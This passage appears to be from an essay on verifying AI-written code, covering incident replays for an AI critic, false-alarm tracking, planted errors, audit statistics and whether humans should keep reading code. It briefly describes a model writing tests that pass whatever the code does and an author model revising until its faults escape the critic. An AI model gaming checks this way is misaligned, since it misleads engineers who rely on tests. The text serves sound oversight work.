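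A team can test whether the loop would now catch the bugs that caused past incidents. The Claude Code team collects pull requests that caused an incident or needed a revert, and engineers who know the code confirm what the bug was and where it arose. The team runs the AI reviewer on this collection every day and scores it again whenever they change its instructions, tools or model.

The replay has to hide everything that happened later, because a critic that can see the repair can easily find the fault. Even a careful replay gives only a rough estimate when the collection is small. If a loop catches 28 of 40 past faults, the best estimate of its detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. The team should also keep the newest incidents aside as a separate test, because it may tune the critic to catch the particular faults in the replay.

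Testing the critic on past faults doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms. To measure that, the Claude Code team records whether people fixed the problem a comment described, called the comment wrong, said the behaviour was intentional or decided it didn't matter. The team also counts review rounds. After the case that ran to more than fifty rounds, it changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, while the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The number of rounds would also fall if the critic stopped noticing faults, so the team tracks its detection rate too.

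Planted errors can test parts of the process that past incidents may not have tested. To test the risk classifier, an engineer could hide a change to customers' permissions inside what looks like a documentation fix and see whether the classifier sends it to a person. Planting a few errors in the changes people read would also measure how well human reviewers catch them. The program has to block any change with a planted error from merging, even if reviewers approve it.

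The tests also need checking. 一色 warns that a model may write a test that passes whatever the code does, such as one that only checks whether "true" equals "true". 一色 suggests spot-checking the tests by deliberately breaking the code to see whether they fail. If someone removes the `max` from the last version of the log function, a test that requests five entries from a log of three should fail. If it still passes, it does not provide an external check of that case.

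Incidents reveal only the faults that somebody noticed, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A random audit of unread changes avoids both problems. If an auditor examines 300 of them and finds no fault, we can calculate the highest fault rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result. The chance that all 300 are sound is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of changes examined gives approximately the same limit.

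The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a fault. An auditor who catches only half can show only that the rate is below about 2%. Auditors should therefore get much more time per change than ordinary reviewers, and should run the code where possible.

Even a fault rate below 1% can let through many faulty changes when volume is high. In the example with 1,000 changes a day, people leave 900 unread, and 1% of those is 9 faulty changes a day. More than 30,000 changes a day enter Anthropic's main repository, and 1% of those would be over 300. The harm depends on how serious the faults are, so it makes sense to audit each risk tier separately. Finding no faults in 300 documentation corrections gives no information about the billing code.

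The audit doesn't have to take much attention away from risky changes. If the team examines 15 unread changes a day, it will have a sample of 300 in twenty working days. If each takes as long as an ordinary review, people can still read the 85 riskiest changes each day. A thorough audit takes longer per change, so the team could spread it over two months.

A team can then use the results to decide when to relax a rule. Anthropic did something similar with its security reviews of planned launches. Once it was confident that Claude rated risk accurately, it let teams approve their own projects when Claude rated the risk low enough. A team should also be able to use the results to tighten a rule, and it would do well to decide before the audit how many faults would trigger that.

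### Should people stop reading code?

The best argument for ending routine code reading is that engineers could better spend the time on other work, such as writing tests. Ten minutes of reading a change may catch a fault once, but a good test written in that time can catch the same fault in every later change. Wang's team considers "did a human read the code?" an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, says Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code, and argues that at this scale agents must be able to verify their work with evidence.

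This argument is persuasive for changes that have strong tests and can be reversed quickly, and people probably add little by skimming them. It is less persuasive when nobody can write the test because the requirement is a promise to a customer or a judgment about design. Someone also has to notice when a test is missing, and engineers do that partly by reading code.

Others would spend the money on a critic from another developer, which wouldn't tire after fifty changes as a person might. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 31% of the planted errors that Claude had missed. If it did as well on the 20 faults in the example, it would stop about 6, one more than people would by reading the riskiest tenth. At Cloudflare's average of $1.19 per review, 1,000 reviews would cost $1,190, or about $190 per fault. Human review would cost $2,000 for 5 faults, or $400 each.

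The comparison is rough, because Song's experiment was small and Cloudflare's price doesn't include the time developers spend on false alarms. But a team can use a second critic alongside human reviewers. If the critic stops 6 faults and half of the remaining 14 are in the riskiest tenth, reviewers who still catch half of the faults they see will stop another 3 or 4. A team that can afford only one extra critic could run it on the riskiest tenth alone, where it would stop about 3 faults for $119.

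Human review is useful because models make some of the same mistakes, and an author model that revises until a critic approves may end up with work whose faults the critic can't detect. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a team whose review bot can request changes but never approve them. The bot ends each review by recommending how much effort a person should spend, from minimal to high, and a person always signs off. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* also requires approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. It asks people to judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

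When a person must sign off on every change, the sign-off can easily become a formality. Reviewers with time to spend ten minutes on each of 100 changes would have only one minute for each of 1,000. Anthropic already worries that Claude Code users approve permission prompts out of habit. Cortex's effort ratings reduce the problem, but a sign-off with "minimal" effort may do more to protect the company's audit trail than its customers.

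The referee is more useful for settling a disagreement or deciding whether work should continue. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, Claude only added caveats in response to the critic's objections to the two papers. A researcher who had read those objections might have abandoned either project early, after a few minutes' work.
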